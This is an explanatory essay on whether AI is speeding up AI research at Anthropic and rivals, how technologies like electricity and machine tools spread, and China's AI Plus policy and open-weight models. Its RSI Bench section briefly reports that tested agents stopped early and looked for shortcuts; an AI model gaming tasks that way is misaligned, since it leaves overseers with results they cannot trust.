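In informal polls on the workplace messaging service Slack in October, Anthropic employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR considered these estimates very weak evidence, because employees answered with little thought and a person's speedup can differ from the company's.

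People also tend to overestimate such gains. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent thought AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier research on the gap between perceived and actual gains. Anthropic's researchers claimed a fourfold gain from Mythos, but Todd cited an estimate from the research organisation Redwood Research that the true figure at the time was about 1.6 (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*).

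In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day to its systems in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Thomas Kwa of METR argued in July that, under standard economic assumptions, the figure still implies that coding agents more than double what each researcher gets done. A rough version of such a calculation treats output as a weighted product of coding and other work. If coding has an exponent of one-third and other work stays the same, eight times as much code doubles output, because $8^{1/3} = 2$.

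When researchers become more productive, progress speeds up by less than their productivity does, because experiments still need compute. If $a$ is 0.5 in the formula above and nothing else changes, Redwood's 1.6-fold gain in labour raises the pace by only 26 per cent, while a 12-fold gain raises it about 3.5 times. For AI to explain all of METR's 1.9, labour would have to rise about 3.6 times. That is well above Redwood's estimate for the earlier model and far below what employees claimed in October, so METR's figure is at least plausible.

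Rising spending on compute complicates this further. Ball mentions two sceptics who work for Anthropic's rivals, David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, both giving personal views. He describes objections that the study lacks empirical rigour because of its redactions, and that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing even faster than its models' capabilities. Ball himself notes that METR ruled out only faster growth in *training* compute. Companies also need inference compute, the computing power used to run finished models, and every frontier laboratory has bought far more of it since the baseline period.

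This objection doesn't show that METR was wrong to credit AI, because automated researchers are models running on chips, and using more of them takes more inference compute. But Anthropic may have sped up because each model is a better researcher than the last or because it runs far more copies, and METR's estimate of 1.9 includes both effects. If the models are better researchers, a lead could feed on itself. If Anthropic is mostly running more copies, a rival with enough money could buy much of the same speed, and the gains would stop growing when the spending did.

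### Weak and strong recursion

Ball works at OpenAI, though he writes the newsletter in a personal capacity. He distinguishes weak recursion, in which a technology is important in making more and better versions of itself, from strong recursion, in which it plans and develops its successor on its own. Weak recursion is common. For example, smiths used iron tools to make more iron, and railways carried the rails for new lines. Ball knows of no historical case of strong recursion. He sees ample evidence of weak recursion at Anthropic and OpenAI, but almost no evidence of strong recursion.

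One of Ball's arguments for this seems mistaken. METR found faster improvement on "well-specified tasks", and Ball suspects that human researchers usually do the specifying. But METR's phrase refers to the tests that measure the finished models, so the finding is weak evidence about who directs the research. METR's other findings support him better. Anthropic's staff said that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and METR concluded that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. However, some researchers described "signs of life" that such contributions could come soon.

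The distinction between weak and strong recursion matters a lot for human control of AI, Ball's main concern, but less for who gets ahead. Hanson's imaginary UberTool needed only weak recursion to take over most of the economy, while Engelbart's team had it too and still failed. Strong recursion would also free research from the limits of human researchers, who need time to read results and decide what to try next. If only one laboratory removed that limit, it could pull away from rivals that had kept up until then.

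### What AI agents can do alone

OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In November 2026 it reported that the success rate on research tasks of two to four hours had risen from 23 to 46 per cent. The effect of that change depends on whether somebody checks the work. If a person can recognise a failure and order another attempt, and each attempt is independent, the average number of attempts falls from 4.3 to 2.2, so the person gets results about twice as fast. If five such tasks must all succeed in a row and nobody catches a mistake, the chance of success rises more than thirtyfold, from about 0.06 per cent to 2 per cent, but is still too low for the agent to be of much use.

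RSI Bench, a test released in December by the company Scale, measures what agents achieve without such help. Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, describe 45 tasks from about 60 AI researchers, covering areas from choosing training data to designing networks. The agent gets a working system, some code and data, and up to 12 hours of computing on an Nvidia H100 chip. It can run experiments and check its progress as often as it likes, but Scale scores the result on a hidden test:

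$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{result} - \text{baseline}}{\text{best possible result} - \text{baseline}}$$

On one task, the baseline solves 11 per cent of problems. An agent that raises this to 74 per cent has gained 63 of the 89 points between the baseline and 100 per cent, so it scores 71. An agent that makes the system worse gets a negative score.

Scale tested 13 models, with three attempts at each task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, closing 29.7 per cent of the gap on average, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 closed 27.4 per cent. No model averaged more than 6.2 per cent on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement has not arrived.

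The pre-training scores may be low partly because of how they are calculated. On some tasks a perfect score requires a loss of zero, which no language model can reach. If such a task starts from a loss of 3.0, an agent that closes 6.2 per cent of the gap to zero lowers the loss to 2.81. By DeepMind's 2022 formula, which puts the unavoidable loss at 1.69, achieving the same improvement through compute alone would take about 2.7 times as much. That would be a valuable discovery if it carried over to large models. Twelve hours on one chip is also too little to reveal ideas like the transformer, whose advantage grows with scale.

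How the agents failed is better evidence against them. They stopped early, tested the wrong ideas and looked for shortcuts. Those are failures of judgement, and a human researcher who supplies the judgement can still find the agents very useful. This is how Anthropic could double its pace with models that do poorly on RSI Bench.

### What a faster pace does to a four-month lead

DeepSeek took about four months to match o1-preview. Suppose a laboratory has a four-month lead when it begins to move at 1.9 times the old pace, and its followers move at $r$ times the old pace. After a year, its lead in months of old-pace progress is

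$$4 + 12 \times (1.9 - r)$$

A lead in progress differs from a lead in time, as in Kokotajlo's corrected argument. The time followers need to reach the leader's year-end position is the lead in progress divided by the followers' pace.

| Followers' pace | Lead in old-pace progress | Time to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 14.8 months | 14.8 months |
| 1.5 times | 8.8 months | 5.9 months |
| 1.9 times, starting four months late | 7.6 months | 4.0 months |
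| 1.9 times from the start | 4.0 months | 2.1 months |

If followers keep to the old pace, one year of automation turns an ordinary lead into one of nearly fifteen months. If they match the leader's speed-up immediately, the gap in progress stays the same and the gap in time almost halves. If they match it four months late, they stay four months behind, like the second of Kokotajlo's two cars, while the gap in progress grows from 4 months to 7.6.

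The lead stays at four months if followers average about 1.7 times the old pace. METR's guess about AI implies that a follower that got as much from AI as Anthropic, but none of the other improvements, would move at 1.72 times the old pace. It would therefore stay roughly four months behind, though it would fall somewhat further behind in progress.

These figures depend heavily on METR's estimate. Followers who don't speed up end the year 7.6 months behind if the leader's pace is 1.3 times the old one, and 28 months behind if it is 3 times. The calculation also assumes a constant pace. If the pace keeps rising, a follower that starts late loses more ground each month it waits. METR saw no evidence of limits on algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress within twelve months, but it changed its view of these limits several times during the study and is not confident about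 them.

### Whether rivals can match it

OpenAI has probably matched most of Anthropic's speedup already. If Anthropic alone had nearly doubled its pace in October 2025, by the following October it would have gained almost eleven months of progress, measured at the old pace, on its closest rival. The published results show nothing close to that gain. OpenAI's best model is slightly ahead of Anthropic's on RSI Bench, and the two companies have taken turns holding the record on ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic could have a larger lead in unreleased models, but OpenAI has unreleased models too.

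For other developers, buying the tools is the easiest way to keep up. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell coding agents, and a developer with its own chips can run open-weight models, though these may lag behind. But the two companies use their newest tools before customers get them. Anthropic's employees thought their best internal model was twice as useful as Mythos 5, and Anthropic had three models in that internal series by October. A developer that rents an older model is in roughly the same position as the late starter in the table.

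It also needs enough compute to run the model at scale. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster whom Zvi quotes, guesses that AI companies use about 10,000 times as much compute on their AIs as outsiders do. Even if the real number is far smaller, a developer that can afford only a few hundred agents can't copy a company that runs hundreds of thousands. Unlike most small laboratories, Google can probably afford to compete at this scale.

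Know-how is harder to buy than a model or a chip. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company redacted METR's report partly to avoid giving others "a roadmap" for going faster. If he is right, part of the speed-up comes from methods that rivals could use if they knew them. This suggests that the lead would shrink quickly if those methods leaked, and that Anthropic will try to prevent a leak. METR has meanwhile told rivals that automated research probably works, and knowing that an approach worked also helped DeepSeek match o1.

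This kind of secret may still last longer than o1's did, because a laboratory can profit from an automated researcher without selling it, and the methods it discovers reach the public only inside a finished model. The share of a leading laboratory's progress that outsiders can't see will therefore probably rise. Kokotajlo's argument about decisive leads depended on this share. Nobody outside the laboratories knows how large it is, and the redacted pages of METR's report are among the few places that might contain evidence.

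So far the advance is smaller than the transformer. In its first year, the faster pace gave Anthropic nearly eleven months of extra progress, not all of it because of AI, while the transformer provided about four years' worth at once by the rough estimate given earlier. The advance could become much larger if the loop sustains itself. METR assessed only Anthropic, so there is no clear date on which a rival matched the advance, but the test results suggest that OpenAI was never far behind. A few companies with very large supplies of chips seem able to keep pace with one another, and the gap between them and everyone else is more likely to grow.

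Anthropic's gains have been the most visible. In November it was preparing for what could be the largest initial public offering in history. Its customers have gained better models, and some of them develop AI themselves. When Anthropic sells them a new coding agent, they get part of the speed-up that its own researchers began getting a few months earlier.

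## Machine tools, electricity and computers, where adoption counted more than invention

A company can buy one of Anthropic's coding agents in an afternoon but may need years to reorganise its work around the agent. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks this reorganisation largely determines which countries gain from a new technology. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) makes the fullest historical case for the ecosystem view. Ding writes about the economic power of nations, so his argument is much more relevant to who will gain most from AI than to who will build AGI first.

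### Two theories of how nations rise

Ding disputes leading-sector theory, which holds that a country rises by being first in a few new, fast-growing industries and taking most of the profits while its lead lasts. In a review of the book, the IMF (2024) credits historians such as Paul Kennedy with popularising this theory. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner, who attributes the rise of past leading powers to "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors".

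Ding gives more weight to general-purpose technologies, which most industries can use, which keep improving, and which lead to further inventions in the industries that adopt them. Their benefits arrive late because each industry has to adapt the technology to its own work, but they reach most of the economy. He thinks the country that rises is the one that adopts such a technology most widely, wherever it was invented.

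A rough formula shows why breadth matters. If industry $i$ makes up a share $s_i$ of the economy and its productivity rises by $g_i$, the whole economy's productivity rises by about

$$g \approx \sum_i s_i g_i$$

Doubling productivity in an industry that makes up 3 per cent of the economy adds about 3 per cent to output. A technology that raises productivity by 15 per cent across 60 per cent of the economy adds 9 per cent. A defender of leading-sector theory can reply that a new industry's share may grow quickly, and that its early profits can pay for the next invention.

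Ding attributes differences in adoption mainly to what he calls skill infrastructure, meaning the schools, professional bodies and university-industry links that produce large numbers of competent engineers. A few brilliant scientists may be enough to invent a technology, but the thousands of ordinary firms that adopt it need people who can make it work.

### Britain, America and Japan

To explain Britain's rise between about 1780 and 1840, Ding emphasises machine tools, which cut and shape metal into parts for other machines. Explanations of this period usually centre on cotton and steam. In 1774 John Wilkinson built a boring machine accurate enough to make cylinders for James Watt's steam engine, and around 1800 Henry Maudslay developed a lathe that cut precise screws. With tools like these, British workshops could build better machinery for almost any trade.

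France had inventors as good as Britain's, and their inventions included the Jacquard loom and chlorine bleaching. But Britain had far more mechanics and instrument makers who could install a machine, repair it and adapt it to a new use. Most had learned through apprenticeships, while France concentrated its technical education in a few elite schools. Even in Britain, adoption was slow. In about 1830, more than half a century after Watt's first engines were installed, British industry still got roughly as much power from water as from steam.

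By 1914 the United States had overtaken Britain to become the largest industrial power. Leading-sector theorists usually credit this rise to steel, electricity, chemicals and cars, but American firms pioneered fewer than a third of the important innovations in those four industries, according to a *New Yorker* article that Princeton University Press quotes on its page for the book. In chemicals, for example, an English chemist made the first synthetic dye in 1856, and German companies later made most of the world's supply.

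Ding again credits machine tools, which American manufacturers used to make interchangeable parts. If every copy of a part is nearly identical, workers can assemble a product without filing each piece to fit. The method spread from guns to sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars. An 1862 law gave states land to fund colleges that taught engineering, and professional societies agreed on standard sizes for screws and other parts. British employers still relied mostly on apprenticeship, which had served them well a century earlier, and Britain trained far fewer engineers in colleges.

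Japan's challenge to the United States in the 1970s and 1980s is the hardest case for leading-sector theory. Japanese companies led in consumer electronics, and by the late 1980s they sold about half of the world's semiconductors. Many Americans expected Japan to become the leading economic power, but it never did. Ding argues that the United States kept its lead by using computers in many more industries. American universities began setting up computer science departments in the 1960s and trained many software engineers, while Japanese universities expanded the subject much more slowly.

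### Why factories took forty years to gain from electricity

Electricity plays a small part in Ding's account of the years before 1914 because most of its benefits came later. The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in a 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. Economists were wondering why computers had done so little for productivity, and David pointed out that people in 1900 could have asked the same about electric motors. Thomas Edison had opened his first power stations in 1882, but electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and only reached about half around 1920.

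A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned a long shaft under the ceiling. Belts ran from the shaft to each machine. The shaft turned all day even if only a few machines were working, and a fault could stop the whole building. Machines that needed the most power had to stand near the engine, so factories packed several floors closely around it, regardless of the order of the work.

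Factory owners first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but changed little else. Next they used several motors, each driving a group of machines. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, switch off the idle ones and move the factory into a cheaper single-storey building with better light.

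Few owners wanted to pay for this while their old factories still worked. Suppose a steam-powered factory costs $10 to run for each unit of output, an electric one costs $7, and building either kind adds $4 per unit. The owner of an existing steam factory keeps it, because running it costs $10 per unit and replacing it with an electric one would cost $11. Someone building a new factory chooses electricity, because steam would cost $14. The better technology therefore spreads only as fast as old factories wear out and new ones open. Electric power also had to become cheaper, and engineers and architects had to learn how to design a good electric factory.

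In the 1920s American manufacturing productivity grew about five percentage points a year faster than in the previous decade. David found that growth in electric motors statistically accounted for about half of this acceleration. Other improvements may have come at the same time, so this does not prove that motors caused all of it, but the timing fits his account well.

People who compare AI with these technologies disagree about how fast it is spreading. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) describes AI as spreading faster and more broadly than any technology in history, citing the hundreds of millions of people who began using it within a few years. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) describes its spread at work as fast but not unprecedented. It puts the gap between breakthrough and first usable product at 14 years for electricity and six years for both computing and AI. For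 AI, it counts AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, as the breakthrough and GPT-2, from 2019, as the product.

These intervals depend heavily on the choice of dates, since hardly anyone outside research used GPT-2. They also end before the productivity gains begin. The same timeline treats the IBM PC of 1981 as the mass standard for computing and ChatGPT as the equivalent for AI. American productivity growth picked up in about 1995, 14 years after the IBM PC. With the same delay after ChatGPT, productivity gains from AI would begin in 2036.

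### From method to adoption

The best-known application of this history to AI is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so they don't mean that AI will be unimportant. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, because a better model is only the start of a long process.

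They divide the process into four stages. In legal research, for example, researchers develop a language model, a company turns it into a tool that finds and cites cases, and lawyers learn when to trust it. Law firms then have to change how they train junior staff and charge clients, and courts may need new rules. The table draws partly on slides that Narayanan presented at a World Bank conference.

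| Stage | How to measure progress | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Developing methods and models | Benchmarks | Finding new ideas and getting data from real use |
| Building products | Studies of how much the product helps people | Making it reliable in unusual situations |
| Early adoption | Surveys of use | How quickly people learn and change their habits |
| Adaptation | Economic statistics | Reorganising companies and changing laws |

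The later stages can also hold up the earlier ones. Developers have trained their models on most of the useful text on the internet, and Narayanan argues that AI must now learn more by doing things. Engineers can't make a driverless car safe, for example, until it has met rare situations on real roads, but nobody will allow many unsafe cars on the road. Prospect adds that hospital systems for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, have often failed in real use.

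*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* is Narayanan and Kapoor's September 2025 reply to their critics. Its main point about speed is that a company can release a feature to millions of people overnight, but the technology has diffused only when people use it for something that matters. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1 per cent of its users used them on a given day. About 12 per cent of American doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent in 2023.

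Narayanan's slides make the same point about work, using figures from a 2024 survey study by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. Some 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The economists estimated the gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 per cent, which implies that AI saved about a quarter of the time in the hours when people used it. At that rate, using AI for every working hour would save only a quarter of the total. Larger gains would require better models or, as with the electric factory, a different way of organising the work. Both use and models have changed a lot since 2024, but the distinction between access and use still holds.

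### Whether AGI could do the work of adoption

Unlike an electric motor, AGI could do much of the intellectual work that adoption takes, such as designing a better factory, studying how an office runs, connecting its records and teaching its staff. If so, the delays in adopting earlier technologies may be a poor guide to how quickly AGI would spread. Sarma and colleagues call the disagreement over this the diffusion crux. Narayanan's own predictions lend the objection some support. The forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* describes an interview in which he imagines chief executives handing most of their big decisions to AI. An AI that could make those decisions well could presumably also plan how the company should adopt it.

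AGI would shorten some of the delays David described much more than others. It could work out a good factory layout in days, a task that took engineers decades of trial and error. It could not build power stations as quickly, and it would also need data centres, plus robots for physical work. Owners would still be reluctant to scrap working equipment, but they might be forced to by new companies built around AI, which would have no old equipment or habits to replace.

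Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many of the obstacles lie outside the AI system, so the system can't remove them by improving its own design. Air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the harm in the delay, because of regulation and the difficulty of getting many organisations to change together. They also note that AI often speeds up parts of a job that weren't holding it back. In law, both sides may use AI to write longer and cleverer arguments, which makes more work for everyone without improving justice.

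The military offers a more recent example. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* cites reports that American forces planned operations in Iran with a Claude model that was 20 months old, partly because security certification can take more than a year. Better models were available, but the certifiers had not approved them. An AI could prepare the paperwork much faster, but officials would probably still want to take their time over the decision, especially if they distrusted the AI.

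Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, similarly mock forecasts that treat AGI as a universal solvent for human institutions. That is a fair complaint about careless forecasts, but a careful forecaster needs only to claim that AGI would remove most of the delay. The outcome depends on how much of it AGI can't touch. Suppose adoption normally takes $T$ years, a share $h$ of that time depends on people or physical processes that AI can't speed up, and AI does the rest $s$ times faster. The new delay is

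$$T' = T\left(h + \frac{1-h}{s}\right)$$

If adoption normally takes 40 years, and all but a fraction $h$ of that delay goes ten times faster, adoption takes 22 years when $h$ is one-half and under eight when $h$ is one-tenth. Nobody knows $h$, and it surely varies. It may be very low for a new software company and high for a hospital. *AI is not normal technology* rejects the "normal" label but accepts that adoption will be slow where safety is critical.

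AI researchers don't seem to have firm views about the delay either. In 2023, their median date for the full automation of labour was 69 years later than their median date for machines that outperform people at every task. According to Sarma and colleagues, the gap was 104 years in a survey a year earlier.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. In 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to that. METR's finding that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace should make them somewhat less confident, but it is weak evidence about how quickly hospitals and regulators will adapt. AI laboratories adopt AI unusually quickly because their staff build the tools, work on computers, and need few people's permission to change how they work. A laboratory could therefore gain a large lead in capability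 while the rest of the economy is still adapting. Ding's cases and David's evidence on factories do not rule this out.

### Three cases, chosen with hindsight

Ding studied only three cases, and he knew how each had ended. In an interview with ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, he said that he began with the historical cases to find lessons for AI, and that the evidence in all of them pointed away from the standard story. He also chose the industrial revolutions that leading-sector theorists use to support their view, so he could not pick only cases that suited him.

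This answers the charge that Ding picked his cases unfairly, but it leaves him a lot of freedom in explaining them. Someone picking the most important general-purpose technology in 1900 would probably have chosen electricity, but Ding credits machine tools. The institutions that mattered also changed, from apprenticeships to engineering colleges to computer science departments, and it is much easier to identify the right one afterwards. Each result also has other possible explanations. The United States had a huge domestic market and plentiful resources. Japan's share and property prices collapsed in the early 1990s, and its workforce began to shrink soon afterwards.

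The economist Paul Krugman thinks electrification is a good comparison for AI but gives equal weight to two other episodes: the great rise in productivity after the Second World War, which did not depend on radical new technologies, and the boom that computers brought in the 1990s and 2000s, which ended disappointingly early. The post-war boom fits Ding's emphasis on spreading existing technology. The computer boom fits it less well, because it suggests that wide adoption may bring a smaller or briefer gain than electrification did.

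Ding also finds that, across many countries between 1995 and 2020, those with better software engineering education tended to use computers more. This broader comparison tests only whether skills lead to adoption. Ding's larger claim, that adoption decides which great power comes out ahead, still rests on three industrial revolutions.

### Why the theory does not simply favour China

Ding's research on China suggests that the country will not gain most from AI even if adoption matters most, contrary to what many people infer. Graylin argues that advantage now goes to whoever deploys AI most effectively, and that Chinese companies are deploying "good enough" AI on a massive scale while American ones chase AGI. Ding accepts something close to the first of these claims.

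In a 2023 article, he measured countries' ability to invent separately from their ability to spread inventions. China's average world ranking was in the teens for invention but in the forties for diffusion. He calls this gap a diffusion deficit, and argues that analysts who look mainly at research papers, patents and leading companies overrate China as they once overrated the Soviet Union. He thinks the United States is better placed to spread AI because it has stronger links between universities and industry and many more universities that can train AI engineers.

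Most of this evidence predates China's AI Plus plan and its leading open models, and a government can try to correct a weakness it knows about. Large numbers of chatbot users and model downloads would not be enough to show that China has corrected this one, because Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between access and use applies to China as much as to America. Productivity gains in ordinary Chinese factories and hospitals would be much stronger evidence.

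### Where the inventions went

Inventors and their countries rarely kept these technologies to themselves for long. Britain banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but Samuel Slater, who had learned to run Richard Arkwright's cotton-spinning machines, left for America in 1789. By the end of 1790 he had similar machines working in Rhode Island, about twenty years after Arkwright's patent. Edison's company opened its London power station in January 1882, eight months before the one in New York. Intel began selling the first successful dynamic memory chip in 1970, and Japanese companies led that market by the early 1980s.

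Copying these technologies was much easier than adopting them. One experienced mechanic, Samuel Slater, was enough to start a cotton mill, and Edison could ship a generator across the Atlantic in weeks, but factories needed about forty years to make good use of electricity. The eventual gains were very large but came too gradually for any single year to look like a breakthrough. Much of the benefit went to countries and firms that had invented little of the technology, such as American manufacturers who built on British machine tools. An open-weight model is even easier to copy than a spinning machine, so the skills and institutions needed to use it probably matter more than they did in Slater's time.

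## China's AI Plus plan and its open models

China's government is trying to build those skills and institutions. In August 2025 the State Council, the country's cabinet, told every ministry and province to use AI across the economy under a policy called AI Plus. Chinese companies have meanwhile released many of their best models for anyone to download. The policy and the open models together make up the largest ecosystem strategy now under way, though the companies have their own reasons for taking part.

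### What the State Council ordered

*Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), a policy document from China's State Council, covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, government and global cooperation. Officials are to promote AI in factory design, crop breeding, teaching, medical diagnosis and disaster warnings, and as a source of companionship.

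Most of the plan's tools are familiar from Chinese industrial policy. The state will provide money, buy AI products and coordinate the supply of computing power. It will also build pilot bases where firms can test applications, and it will tolerate some failed trials. Schools at every level are to teach AI, and universities may give students course credit for contributing to open-source projects. The teaching and the pilot bases come close to what Ding calls skill infrastructure.

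| Year | Adoption target | Wider aim |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Over 70 per cent | Deep integration of AI with the six fields |
| 2030 | Over 90 per cent | AI as a major source of economic growth |
| 2035 | None given | An "intelligent economy and smart society" |

The AI Plus plan contains no budget. In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, Matt Sheehan considers some of its priorities smart and others questionable. He finds the supporting measures vague and largely a rehash of existing policy. Ministries and provinces are supposed to supply the detail. The manufacturing plan, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is a little more concrete. It calls for the deep application of three to five general-purpose models in the sector. The number of models can be checked, but "deep application" still leaves officials plenty of room to declare success.

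### How the plan defines adoption

The State Council doesn't define adoption or specify whether the target percentages refer to people, firms or devices. In the English translation, the targets apply to "new generation smart terminal devices", such as AI phones, cars and robots, and "intelligent agents", which are software that carries out tasks. The Chinese text, *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), adds "and other applications", which could include almost anything.

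Others have interpreted the target in different ways. Digital Watch's *China sets 10-year targets for mass AI adoption* treats it as a share of the population, while The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) treats it as a share of the economy. So does the title of a sceptical commentary by Scott Singer (2025), *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*.

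The choice greatly affects how hard the target is to reach. *Mainland China's Development Report on Generative AI Applications (2025)* (2025), from CNNIC, China's official internet statistics centre, gives 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or 36.5 per cent of the population. Reaching 70 per cent of the population would take about 470 million more. That looks possible, because the National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025) put the number at only about 250 million six months earlier, though the two bodies may have counted differently. If the target refers to devices, China could reach it with almost no extra effort as people replace their phones with ones that include an AI assistant, even if they never use it. If it refers to firms that have changed how they work, 70 per cent by 2027 would be extremely hard to reach.

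According to China Electronics News, several ministries have begun to apply a series of national standards, GB/Z 177-2026, that define AI devices, sort them into grades and explain how to test them. The standards should make it clearer what counts as an AI phone, but they won't measure how people use one.

Rebecca Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, written for the Berlin think tank MERICS, reads the percentages as signals to officials and firms about where to direct their effort. That seems the most sensible reading, but such signals can still cause waste. In DigiChina's essay collection *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes how local governments, trying to meet earlier digital targets, raced to build data centres with little regard for demand.

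### The Five-Year Plan and the Shanghai organisation

In March 2026, China's legislature passed the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counts 52 mentions of AI in it, compared with six in the previous plan. The new plan repeats the six fields of AI Plus and gives much more attention to computing power, which American export controls have made scarce. Schaefer expects the government to send work to underused data centres through a national network, limit local data-centre construction and move firms onto shared cloud services.

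The cloud figures she cites help gauge China's readiness to adopt AI. A state-backed think tank puts cloud use at about 28 per cent in China and 60 per cent in the United States. Chinese state companies and agencies have often preferred to run their own small data centres, which compete for the same limited supply of AI chips and use them less efficiently. In the DigiChina forum, Ben Murphy of CSET describes another old weakness. State universities and institutes produce a far larger share of research breakthroughs in China than in America, and their staff have less reason than companies do to turn breakthroughs into products. He takes the new plan's greater emphasis on companies as an admission that the problem is getting worse. Both points fit Ding's finding that China is better at inventing technology than at spreading it.

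The government has also taken the strategy abroad. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China had proposed a year earlier. *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai* (Gokce, 2026) lists Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos among the founders. The organisation will be based in Shanghai and work on both cooperation and governance. According to a Chinese description quoted in Anadolu Agency's *What to expect from China’s global AI conference*, one of its practical tasks is a platform that matches countries' needs with suppliers.

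The next day, President Xi Jinping presented AI as an international public good. *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (Lim and Wen, 2026) reports that many analysts see the organisation as a rival to Pax Silica, an American-led coalition to secure supplies of chips, AI and critical minerals. Xi also offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). Spread over a hundred countries, that would be 50 places each, which may produce some useful contacts but falls far short of the broad supply of engineers that Ding considers decisive.

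### Why companies give models away

Open models help the government's strategy, but the government did not have to order companies to release them. *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) traces official support for sharing AI to a 2017 national plan. Charles Sun of Yale argues in the DigiChina forum that the state mostly makes it profitable for companies to do what it wants. For example, when government buyers compare bids, they may soon treat domestic products as 20 per cent cheaper than they are.

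Chinese AI companies release their models' weights partly to reach more users. A young company in Hangzhou can't easily build a worldwide sales force, but a programmer in Nairobi can download its model and have a product running the same week. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes the usual business plan, which is to give away the model, let others build software around it, and charge for support and related services. A popular free model can also bring Alibaba's large cloud business customers who need somewhere to run it.

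Open weights can also help Chinese models gain trust abroad. A foreign bank can run an open-weight model on its own computers, so its customers' data doesn't have to go to China and no government can switch the service off. This appeals to countries that worry about depending on the United States or China. But the bank still can't see what data the model was trained on.

Free weights also push prices down, since any company with suitable chips can sell access to a model. Osaji puts the price per million tokens at about $1.71 for Kimi K2.6, an open model from Moonshot, and $11.25 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. He attributes China's low prices to cheap computing and efficient model designs. Some of the gap probably reflects thin profits instead, since many Chinese AI companies struggle to make money, according to Arcesati.

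Sun offers the most interesting explanation for DeepSeek's releases, which is that a shortage of chips gives a company a reason to publish its model's weights. Suppose 100 customers want a company's model, but it has only enough chips to serve 20. If it keeps the weights private, it serves 20. If it publishes them and 70 customers go to other suppliers, the remaining 30 are still enough to keep its chips fully occupied. With enough chips for all 100, it would lose 70 customers by publishing. Competition from other suppliers may lower the price it can charge, so publishing can reduce its revenue even when chips are short. But it loses much less revenue than it would with enough chips for everyone, which implies that some companies will become less open when their supply improves.

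The evidence on whether open models help with recruitment comes mainly from founders. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, said in a July 2024 interview that open source was more a matter of culture than of business, and that it earned a company respect and helped attract people. Chinese laboratories need something besides money to attract researchers. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), says that they pay roughly an eighth of what American laboratories offer, and that shortages of computing power leave their researchers less free to try new ideas.

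### Whether China is racing to AGI

Commentators often contrast an America chasing AGI with a China that only wants useful products. This describes the Chinese government's published priorities fairly well. AI Plus includes no target for AGI. The Five-Year Plan mentions AGI once, promising to "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence", as translated in Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026). Johanna Costigan, an editor at the DigiChina forum, notes that the government's 2026 work report doesn't mention AGI. She concludes that officials see AGI as a worthwhile long-term pursuit but don't want to stake the country's future on it.

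Costigan also thinks the Chinese phrase in the plan is better translated as "general-purpose AI", which suggests a widely useful tool more than a humanlike mind. The wording is weak evidence, because the phrase is also the ordinary Chinese term for AGI, and the state news agency translated it as AGI. The Politburo had already called for attention to AGI in April 2023.

Readers of the Five-Year Plan disagree about its tone. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls it "remarkably subdued", while MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) highlights a promise of "extraordinary measures" to lead in AI and other technologies. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a government can spend heavily on AI without expecting a machine to transform the world by 2030.

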